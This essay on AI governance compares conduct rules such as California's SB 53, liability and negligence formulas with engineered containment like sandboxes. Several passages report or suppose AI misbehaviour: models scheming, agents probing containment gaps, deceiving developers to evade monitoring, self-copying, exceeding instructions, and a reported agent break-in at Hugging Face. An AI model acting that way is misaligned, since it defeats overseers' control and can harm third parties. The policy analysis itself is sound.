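# Standards of conduct and technical containment as ways to govern advanced AI

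## The difference between a standard of conduct and containment

Standards of conduct and technical containment are two ways of governing a dangerous technology. A standard of conduct is a norm for how a person or organisation ought to act. People can break it, but they face consequences if they do. Containment is a set of engineered limits on what the technology itself can reach or do. Governments and companies now apply both to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

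### Drones near airports

In the United States, nobody may fly a small drone in the controlled airspace around an airport without prior authorisation from air traffic control (*Operation in certain airspace*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The rule works only if the pilot knows about it and either respects it or fears the penalty. Penalties can reach $75,000 per violation, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, can also suspend or revoke a pilot's licence (FAA, 2026).

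The drone maker DJI instead began building a "geofence" into its aircraft in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the software used GPS to compare the drone's position with a map of no-fly zones and warned the pilot through an app. By default, it also stopped the drone from taking off inside a zone or crossing into one, whether or not the pilot agreed with the rule.

A no-fly rule still applies after someone disobeys it. A geofence works only by stopping the aircraft, so if an aircraft gets through because the GPS reading is wrong or the map is out of date, the fence has failed rather than been disobeyed.

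A fence's owner can also open it or take it down. By 2015 DJI was letting users with verified accounts unlock some zones. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US apps would show the old no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots get an alert but can fly on. DJI had built the fence voluntarily and was free to remove it. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* noted that the operator is now solely responsible for staying out.

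Part of DJI's defence was that regulators hold the operator responsible and had not made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. The rest was practical. A pilot could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system and still have to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence, then wait for someone to review the application by hand. Public safety agencies ran into the same delay. The rule had an exception for authorised flights, and the fence could not tell which flights those were. (DJI also insisted that the geofence had always been an educational tool and never an enforcement one, which is an odd description of software that kept aircraft on the ground.)

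The public figures don't settle whether removing the fence made airports less safe. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 601 sightings near US airports in April to June 2026 and 617 in the same months of 2025, but both periods fall after the change. The fourth quarters allow a rough before-and-after comparison, with 382 sightings in 2019 and 304 in 2025. These figures show no surge, but they are weak evidence because a sighting is only a report. When an airliner's crew reported a possible drone on approach to Newark in June 2026, the FAA and police found no evidence of one.

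The same uncertainty applies to enforcement. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. Yet the agency's account of its 2025 enforcement lists fines for just 18 operations, for violations over three years, and several of those had nothing to do with airports. These numbers don't establish a detection rate, but they would not much worry a pilot weighing the odds of being caught. The FAA has nonetheless continued to rely on norms. In 2026 it proposed letting critical facilities obtain drone restrictions over their own land, up to 400 feet, and sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) likens such a restriction to a "virtual no trespassing sign".

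### What people ought to do and what they can do

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has turned this contrast into a general account of regulation. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, begins with London's Gatwick airport, which closed for two days shortly before Christmas 2018 after a reported drone sighting. Some people called for better rules, and the government announced new police powers and a three-mile no-fly zone around airports. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible in practice to fly a drone near an airport or, failing that, could bring the drone down. *Law School 2061*, Lucy's review of two of Brownsword's books, mentions that witnesses reported a drone but no footage exists, so there is some doubt about whether there was one.

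Brownsword calls legal rules *normative* tools because they state what people ought to do. The design of a product or a place can also steer behaviour, which Brownsword calls a *non-normative* tool. In their hardest form, non-normative tools determine only what people can and cannot do, and Brownsword calls this "technological management". The definition that Lucy quotes includes both design that makes an action impossible and automation that removes people from the activity altogether. For example, a speeding fine is a normative tool, while a device that keeps a car within the speed limit is technological management. The EU was proposing such a device for all new cars when Brownsword wrote.

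Technology can also support a rule without replacing it. Brownsword describes a spectrum from soft to hard, with surveillance and identification technologies at the soft end. These make the authorities more likely to detect a violation, but people can still break the rule. Remote ID, the system that US regulators did adopt, is at the soft end because it requires a drone to broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. Likewise, software that records what an AI system does can help someone enforce a rule, but it is part of containment only if it can also stop the system.

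Legal rules rely on punishment or compensation after the event, while technological management aims entirely at prevention. Lucy finds rules lax and indirect by comparison. They are lax because people can choose to break them and risk the penalty, so harm can occur even under perfect enforcement. They are indirect because they must work through the reasoning of the person who might cause the harm. Technological management avoids both weaknesses where it works, but Brownsword, in *Technology As Regulation*, expects resistance to tools that violate dignity or privacy or that people do not trust.

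### Why safety engineers rank barriers above procedures

Safety engineers have long had a default order for using these tools. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US institute for workplace safety research, ranks five ways of protecting workers:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard at its source.
2. Substitution: use something safer, such as plant-based printing ink in place of solvents.
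3. Engineering controls: put a barrier, a guard or ventilation between the hazard and the worker.
4. Administrative controls: train people, rotate jobs, limit who may enter an area.
5. Personal protective equipment: give workers respirators, gloves or hard hats.

In these terms, a standard of conduct is an administrative control and containment is an engineering control. Engineering controls rank higher because they depend less on people. NIOSH says the top three measures work "without significant human interaction", whereas procedures and protective equipment require continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A fixed guard over a blade, for example, protects a tired operator as well as an alert one. Engineering controls can cost more at first, but NIOSH expects them to be cheaper to run over time, especially where they protect many workers.

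The ranking describes how effective each category is in general, and a particular barrier can be much less effective than its category's rank suggests. NIOSH adds that the best engineering controls are part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, need little action from users, prevent users from interfering with them and do not get in the way of the work. DJI's geofence did well on the first three but badly on the last two, because users could unlock some zones and the fence delayed authorised flights.

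Several recent papers apply this way of thinking to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. The guide has three steps: make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, then give users information. The reasoning is close to NIOSH's. Protection built into a product will probably last, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a system is safe, also puts eliminating a hazard before reducing its risk.

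The top of the hierarchy is hard to reach in AI. The nearest thing to inherently safe design is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, so the model never acquires the dangerous ability. Ziosi and colleagues call this filtering "deceptively difficult". It is costly and prone to error, and the evidence for it is mixed. Filtering may robustly prevent a model from learning a complex scientific domain, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove an ability after training, suppress it in most situations, but a determined user can often bring it back.

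Developers also train models to behave well. One common method rewards answers that human raters prefer, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that users can still trick models trained this way into producing harmful output. The paper also cites a claim by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research that a newer training method can cut the risk of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Such training is not containment, because it changes what a model tends to do without restricting what it can reach. Nor is it a standard of conduct in the sense used here, which applies to people and organisations. If elimination is mostly unachievable and training is imperfect, safety depends more on barriers and procedures.

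### Two meanings of containment

The word "containment" has a much wider meaning in debates about AI, largely because of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) defines it as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms" for constraining and controlling technology. He sets aside the literal picture of "a kind of magic box" that seals a technology away, except in extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. He considers regulation an essential part of containment, but not enough by itself.

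That definition covers both rules and barriers, so it doesn't help in comparing them, though it is a reasonable way to describe a whole society's control over a technology. Under it, the FAA's rule and DJI's geofence would each count as containment of drones. From here on, "containment" is used in the narrow engineering sense of limits on what an AI system can reach, change or copy that are meant to hold whatever the system tries to do. One example is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that keeps a program away from everything outside it.

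*Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so containment has to cover copying of the weights as well as the model's actions. Suleyman argues that a technology becomes harder to control as it moves "away from atoms toward bits", and model weights consist entirely of bits.

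An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or browsing the web, to reach a goal. Agents matter here because they act without a person approving each step. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes frontier systems as beginning to act over longer periods with less human oversight, and identifies the central danger as a system that durably operates beyond effective human control. Comparisons with drones and factories mislead on this point because neither a drone nor a solvent has a goal that getting past a barrier would serve. An agent may try any route that seems to lead to its goal, including a gap in its containment.

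*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before public release. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this use than about public launches. A rule that takes effect only on release does not cover this period, but a sandbox can be in place from the first day. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) urges developers to apply established system-safety methods to internal deployment. It does not rank the hazards it identifies, because the incident histories and monitoring data needed to do so are not public.

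One difference between the approaches is who or what they constrain. A standard of conduct acts on people and organisations, who can understand a penalty and have something to lose, while containment acts on the AI system. A fine does not deter software, and a sandbox does not bind the company that owns it, which can switch it off much as DJI switched off the geofencing on its drones.

The other difference is what happens when the constraint fails. If a pilot ignores the airspace rule, the flight has already taken place by the time the FAA acts, but the rule still binds every other pilot and the fine may deter the next one. If a barrier around an AI system fails, the system can reach whatever the barrier was protecting until something else stops it. When DJI removed its geofence, the airspace rule still applied. An agent that gets out of a sandbox may meet a second barrier, or a person with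 the authority to shut it down, but only if someone arranged for that beforehand.

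## How a standard of conduct works

A standard of conduct prevents harm only by changing what somebody decides to do. It must apply to an identifiable person or organisation and set a duty they can follow. Their conduct must leave evidence, someone with authority must detect a breach, and a sanction must follow. The prospect of that sanction must change what that person, or others in the same position, do next. Some people obey because they respect the rule, so evidence, detection and sanctions hardly matter for them. For everyone else, even a well-drafted rule can have no effect if one of these steps is missing.

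### Where the chain breaks

With a drone, the rule clearly applies to the pilot, but with an AI agent it could apply to several parties, including the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it and the employee who gave it a task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It adds that staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular country's jurisdiction.

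A duty fails if people cannot tell what it requires, or if it requires the wrong thing. Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by being precise, but precision often makes the second one worse.

Evidence of compliance usually comes from the people the rule is meant to restrain. American paper mills, for instance, measure their own discharges into rivers and report them every month, so government inspectors mostly check whether the reports are honest. Logs of an AI agent's actions could provide similar evidence, but the company that might be in breach normally decides what to log and how long to keep it. Reported figures are also hard to interpret. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring by regulators could either raise or lower the pollution that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Similarly, reported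 AI incidents could rise because there are more incidents or because companies report them more honestly.

Violations are difficult to detect when the conduct is out of sight. Oil tankers are constantly moving, so the US Coast Guard inspects vessels, watches some oil transfers in port and sends out random patrols. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a survey of regulatory methods, describes an analysis by Cohen which found that more effort on watching transfers and patrolling was associated with smaller spills, while inspections had no apparent effect on average spill size. Chesterman sees a harder problem in AI. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for gene-splicing research, deferring the most dangerous experiments. Nearly all of them worked at public institutions, and they were confident that their colleagues would respect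 a moratorium. AI developers are more scattered and compete with one another, which in Chesterman's view makes any norm difficult to monitor, "let alone police".

A norm may also have no real sanction behind it. The US chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care in 1988. King and Lenox found that participants then cut their toxic releases more slowly than non-participants, although their results predate the trade association's decision to name poor performers publicly. The nuclear industry's equivalent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, seems to have done much better. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* suggests that this may be because the nuclear industry was more concentrated and had a single regulator, which made enforcement against poor performers more likely.

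A sanction has no effect on people who do not notice it. Thornton and colleagues surveyed 233 companies and found that employees could often recall a fine or prison sentence at another firm, but generally underestimated how frequent and how large penalties were. On hearing about a penalty, they were more likely to say they would review their programmes than change what they did. The effect of enforcement can also fade. When Elmira, New York, ran a three-week campaign of advertising, warnings and tickets, seat-belt use rose from 49% to 77%, then fell by more than 10% within four months.

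### Precise rules and open standards

A duty can be a precise rule, such as a speed limit, or an open standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. (Lawyers often reserve "standard" for the open kind, but "standard of conduct" here covers both.) *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator settles what a standard requires afterwards.

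A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, but a standard takes more work to use, because people have to interpret it when deciding how to act and an adjudicator has to interpret it again when judging what they did. A rule is therefore most worth writing for conduct that many people repeat in much the same way. Kaplow also expects people's conduct to match a rule more closely than a standard, provided they can easily find out how the rule applies to their plans.

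A rule might require a company that runs AI agents to keep a log of every agent session for twelve months, while a standard might require it to take reasonable care that its agents do not enter systems they have no permission to use. The rule is easy to follow and quick to check, but it covers many harmless sessions, and a company can comply with it even when its agents cause damage. The standard covers that case and can be applied to new technology, but the company may not learn what counts as reasonable care until after an accident. If the answer depends on how much a precaution would have cost, the company also has a reason to exaggerate, because the regulator does not know the true figure.

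Kaplow's reasoning favours open standards for frontier developers, because there are few of them and their methods change quickly, so detailed rules would be expensive per firm and soon out of date. The severity of the possible harm favours detailed rules, because a standard whose content is settled only after the first disaster gives little guidance on how to avoid it.

### Rules about equipment, results or planning

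Regulators also have to decide which part of a firm's activity to regulate. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that activity into planning, acting and output, and match a type of regulation to each. Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires the firm to study its own risks and draw up its own controls. Technology-based regulation, also called design regulation, applies to acting and prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation applies to output and sets a result, but leaves the method to the firm.

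For a company running AI agents, a design rule might require a sandbox with no internet connection. A performance rule might prohibit any unauthorised access to outside systems and let the company decide how to prevent it. A management-based rule would require the company to list the ways its agents could get out, write procedures for each, train its staff, monitor the results and revise the plan. A frontier developer's safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks, is a plan of this kind.

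Coglianese and Lazer advise choosing among performance rules, equipment requirements and management-based regulation according to what the government can find out. If it can measure results cheaply, a performance rule is viable and usually costs less than prescribing equipment, because firms can look for the cheapest method. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good design and require it. Neither option works well where results are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing. The firms then know much more than the government about their own risks, and management-based regulation is meant to use that knowledge.

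AI mostly fits this last description. The results of a developer's precautions are hard to measure, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the precautions were adequate. Frontier developers may not differ from each other as much as a fish cannery differs from a slaughterhouse, but Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as a form of difference, and AI changes extremely fast.

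Food safety regulation shows what such a duty involves. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each stage of processing. A plant has to identify the points where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each and check that it stays within the limit. If it goes over, it has to find the cause, fix it and keep the affected product off the market. The plant chooses its own limits and methods without prior approval, but inspectors can review its records, take samples and later rule that its plan was inadequate.

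Some planning laws require less than this. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse that use and write a plan to reduce it. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out. The plans are also confidential, so neighbours cannot put pressure on a firm that ignores its plan.

The argument for letting firms write their own rules is that they know their operations best, and their managers and staff are more likely to accept rules they wrote themselves. The danger is that firms will write plans only to satisfy the regulator. The regulator then has to judge whether a firm has planned in good faith, which is much harder than checking whether it has installed a piece of equipment. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the United States made safety plans compulsory for offshore drilling. It added independent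 audits of the plans and gave every employee the power to stop work in a dangerous situation, and neither measure depends on the sincerity of whoever wrote the plan.

### What planning laws achieved

The best evidence on whether planning duties work comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Fourteen US states adopted Massachusetts-type laws in the 1990s, which created a natural experiment. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those subject to such laws with those that were not. The study looked at changes in the total quantity of toxic chemicals released, at activities to prevent pollution, and at the number of chemicals each plant reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register.

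Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* reports Bennear's estimate of the reduction as 30%, but adds that the difference had disappeared once the laws had been in place for six years. The first round of planning may have uncovered the cheap improvements and left little for later rounds to find, or managers may have stopped paying attention. These explanations have different implications for AI, since a developer whose technology keeps changing should keep finding new things to fix, but can lose interest as easily as anyone else.

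Bennear's result depends on what plants report, and plants have to report a chemical only above certain thresholds. A plant that drops just below a threshold disappears from the figures even though it still pollutes. Stavins and Miller's progress report on the research project behind Bennear's study, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), estimates that this effect could account for up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts. Ignoring the effect could also put plants in the wrong quarter of a pollution ranking 45% of the time. Bennear's comparison between states removes some of this distortion if plants everywhere drop below the thresholds at the same rate, but not if planning laws give them an extra reason to do so.

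So a duty to plan can change behaviour even when the law does not dictate the outcome, at least for a few years. Toxic releases are a favourable test, though, because plants release chemicals all the time and the amounts can be measured. AI developers would be planning mainly for rare events, and there is no comparable register of measurements to check their plans against.

### How much care is reasonable

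The most familiar open standard is the duty to take reasonable care, and failing in it is negligence. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, reduced the idea to a formula in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings while its attendant was away. A precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice *P* should be the reduction in probability that the precaution brings.

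In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company lets an AI agent work on its customers' financial records. If nobody checks the agent's work, it has a 2% chance each year of destroying records, which would cost customers $30 million. Having an employee approve every deletion would cost $200,000 a year and lower the chance to 0.5%. A second approver would cost another $200,000 a year and lower it to 0.2%.

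| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| One approver | $200,000 | 0.5% | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| Two approvers | $400,000 | 0.2% | $60,000 | $460,000 |

The first approver reduces the expected loss by $450,000 for $200,000, so the company is negligent if it does without one. The second reduces it by only $90,000 for the same price, and the company may reasonably decline. Expected harm of $150,000 a year remains. Under a negligence rule the customers bear it, because the company took due care. Under strict liability the company pays for the harm however careful it was, and its total costs are those in the last column. It would still choose one approver, since that is the cheapest option. If courts work perfectly, then, the two rules produce the same amount of care and differ in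 who pays for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to ask whether it should be running the agent at all. (Some proposals would apply strict liability when an AI system escapes its developer's control.)

The answer is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. The first approver is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than two-thirds of a percentage point, and for a new kind of agent, people may not know whether the reduction is 1.5 points or 0.5.

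But a company cannot escape the duty by pleading that its agent was unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have already made that kind of harm foreseeable, even if its exact form is not. In their view, a responsible director could not deploy an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. California is now testing how much care the law requires of developers. In a suit filed on 16 November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

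### The deterrence sum

Whatever the duty, someone who cares only about money will compare the gain from breaking it with the expected penalty. In symbols, a penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. Rearranged, the penalty has to exceed *G* divided by *p*.

A developer might gain $5 million by skipping safety tests it had promised to carry out, with a 10% chance of being caught (both numbers are invented). If the penalty is $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the expected penalty is $100,000, or a fiftieth of the gain. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter the developer. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even a certain fine of $1 million is less than the $5 million gain. The law would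 deter this developer only if the state found several violations in the same conduct, or if the developer feared something other than the fine.

*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* calls the aim of preventing every breach "absolute deterrence". The alternative, "optimal deterrence", ties the penalty to the harm, so that people still break the rule when doing so benefits society more than it hurts. The penalty should equal the harm if the authorities catch every breach, and be twice the harm if they catch only half. Optimal deterrence is sensible for small oil spills but less useful for a catastrophe whose harm nobody can price. In that case, a regulator would do better to base the penalty on the developer's gain, which someone could at least estimate.

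Real penalties are seldom close to either target. The Coast Guard's statute capped the penalty at $5,000 per spill. According to Cohen's analysis, that was probably too low to secure compliance for large spills, while the penalties for small ones were too high. Failing to report a spill carried a harsher penalty of up to $10,000 and a year in jail, which makes sense when the regulator depends on polluters to report themselves.

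Yet firms obey more often than that calculation predicts. Harrington found surprisingly high compliance with US air and water pollution rules despite infrequent inspections and rare penalties. Part of the reason is that firms can lose more than the fine. When Oregon's environmental regulator surveyed 450 companies, 70% indicated that bad publicity or the risk of exposure would outweigh any savings from breaking the rules. Enforcement against one firm can also deter others. Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine in the pulp and paper industry cut the probability of a violation statewide by 64% the following year.

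That is hard to reconcile with the survey in which employees underestimated penalties and were mostly unmoved by news of them. The studies covered different industries, and Shimshack and Ward measured violations while Thornton and colleagues asked people what they knew and what they would do. The Oregon survey may help explain the difference, since firms there seem to respond more to the prospect of an inspection than to the size of another firm's fine. In the three years before the survey, 38% of companies had changed something after hearing about an inspection elsewhere, but only 14% had done so after hearing about a penalty.

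Regulators can use this by concentrating inspections on firms with poor records. A firm with a clean record then risks more frequent inspections as well as a fine if it breaks the rules. This approach should suit frontier AI fairly well, because there are few developers to watch and all of them would hear about a penalty against one. But the gain from getting ahead of a competitor may be far larger than anything at stake for a paper mill, and developers' concern for their reputations cannot make up for a regulator's inability to inspect them.

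### Liability after harm or regulation before it

Society can make people pay for the harm they cause, or it can regulate their conduct before any harm occurs. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis published in a law journal the following year, identifies four conditions that bear on the choice:

- whether private parties or the government know more about the risky activity
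- whether those responsible might be unable to pay for the full harm
- whether they might never face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to administer

Liability works well when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, because a firm facing the full cost of an accident can work out the right precautions itself. It also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts act only after something has gone wrong. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably not be sued. Shavell concludes that the state should usually directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

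Liability is poorly suited to advanced AI on the two middle conditions, the likelihood of a lawsuit and the ability to pay. A victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular agent, or the agent to a company, and when harm is spread thinly over millions of people, none of them may have enough reason to sue. Ability to pay is the more serious problem, because a firm can lose no more than it owns.

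Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model causes $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay at most $2 million. A precaution that costs $10 million a year would halve the risk. It would spare the public $50 million of expected harm a year, so omitting it would be negligent under the Hand formula. But it would save the developer only $1 million, so a developer guided by liability alone would not buy it. Even the prospect of a court finding it negligent and awarding the full $100 billion would not change this, because the developer can lose only the $2 billion it has. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". The developer would need at least $20 billion in assets before the precaution saved it as much as it cost.

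One remedy is to make the firm put up money in advance. Companies drilling for gas on US federal land have to post a bond, which they lose if they fail to clean up. But the required bond can become too small over time. A driller could cover a single lease for $10,000, or all its leases in the country for $150,000, and by 2015 the government had not raised those amounts for more than 50 years, even for inflation. A bond large enough for the worst case, on the other hand, shuts out firms that cannot raise the money, and hardly any company could post $100 billion. Compulsory insurance spreads the cost, but an insurer also has limited assets, and it can reward careful firms with lower premiums only if it can identify them.

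Prior regulation avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the firm can pay after a disaster. An inspector can require the $10 million precaution before any harm occurs and back it with a penalty the developer can afford but would rather not pay. However, the inspector may not know whether this precaution is the right one. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the appropriate level, and that using both is generally better for society. Regulation can set a minimum for firms that liability would not deter, while liability gives firms with enough to lose a reason to act on what they know and the regulator doesn't.

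### Standards for the AI system itself

So far the duties have all fallen on people and organisations. Several legal scholars would also apply standards to the AI system's conduct, though they disagree about who should hold the duty.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI programs by objective standards. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, and an AI program arguably intends nothing, so a company could avoid such a rule by giving the job to software. The law already uses objective standards when it cannot or need not establish what someone was thinking. A court can ask whether the system's behaviour met the level of care expected of a reasonable person, or it can treat the system as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies that design and deploy the system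 are still responsible, much as an employer answers for its staff.

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors go further in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when the person they work for orders it. A human subordinate may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, which is a check on powerful people, especially in government. They worry that "AI henchmen", agents that obey every order, would remove that check. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them the rights of a legal person. They think this is now practical because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so nobody has to translate the law into code first.

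Blycha and colleagues propose an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" that would build the law into the systems around an AI agent. A register would tie each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Each system would also carry machine-readable legal terms, cryptographically bound to it, and software would check its actions against those terms as it worked. The terms could include the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. For example, if an agent were about to send customer data abroad, the software could check whether its owner had authorised the transfer and whether privacy law allowed it. They contrast this with enforcement that a company designs for itself, which may limit the resources an agent can reach without establishing whose authority it is acting under.

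Much of this would repair the ordinary chain, because the register would identify someone to hold responsible and the records would provide evidence. If the software could also block an unlawful act or revoke the agent's authority, that part would be a barrier and would need the same scrutiny as any other. The architecture is still a proposal, which lists a threat model and empirical validation among the remaining work.

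An obvious objection to setting a standard for an AI system is that no one can fine or jail a model. It has no money to lose, and there is no reason to think a prison sentence would matter to it. Without a sanction, a legal duty on the model might be little more than a hope that it will comply.

Supporters can reply that training and operator liability take the place of punishment. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal acts, correcting it thousands of times before anyone relies on it, which no court could do with a person. The business that deploys the model can still be fined. If it has to pay for the model's breaches, it will want a model that follows the law, and developers will have a reason to train one. Tribunals have already held operators to account in simple cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

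The reply is reasonable, but both halves have limits. Training cannot guarantee what a model will do in a situation the developer never thought of. The operator's liability, like any other, works only if the operator can be found and can pay. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework among its limits, and they cite a warning from Anthropic that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If a copy ran on machines that nobody admitted to owning, there would be no identifiable operator to hold liable.

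## Conduct rules for frontier AI developers and how well they are followed

Regulators can easily find frontier developers because there are few of them, they have offices and assets, and many are in California. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It was the first US law written for these companies, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

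### What California requires

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A few duties apply to all of these developers, but most apply only to "large" ones, which had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. A model must be likely enough to contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share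 price does not count as property damage.

A large developer's main duty under the Act is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model evades oversight while the company is using it internally. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards, so a developer could choose a high threshold or describe a weak sandbox and still comply as long as it followed its framework.

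California's law is management-based regulation, but it is stricter in one respect than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. A developer that breaks its own plan violates the California law, whereas Massachusetts let firms ignore the plans they wrote. This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. A developer can change its plan, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

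By the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also have published a transparency report. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All of this can go into the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but giving it to an outside tester does not count.

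A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. The public cannot obtain these summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

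- Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

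Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the first heading until the theft led to an injury. For the same reason, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seems not to have been covered.

The Act also protects employees whose work concerns these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger to the public, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This part of the Act defines an incident more broadly, to include a theft of model weights that damages only property. These employees are useful to a regulator because they can provide evidence that the company did not select.

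A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or report what the Act requires, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model has duties under the Act but does not face this fine for neglecting them.

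### Why developers write their own rules

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 was meant to carry it out. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included compulsory outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, but the law does not.

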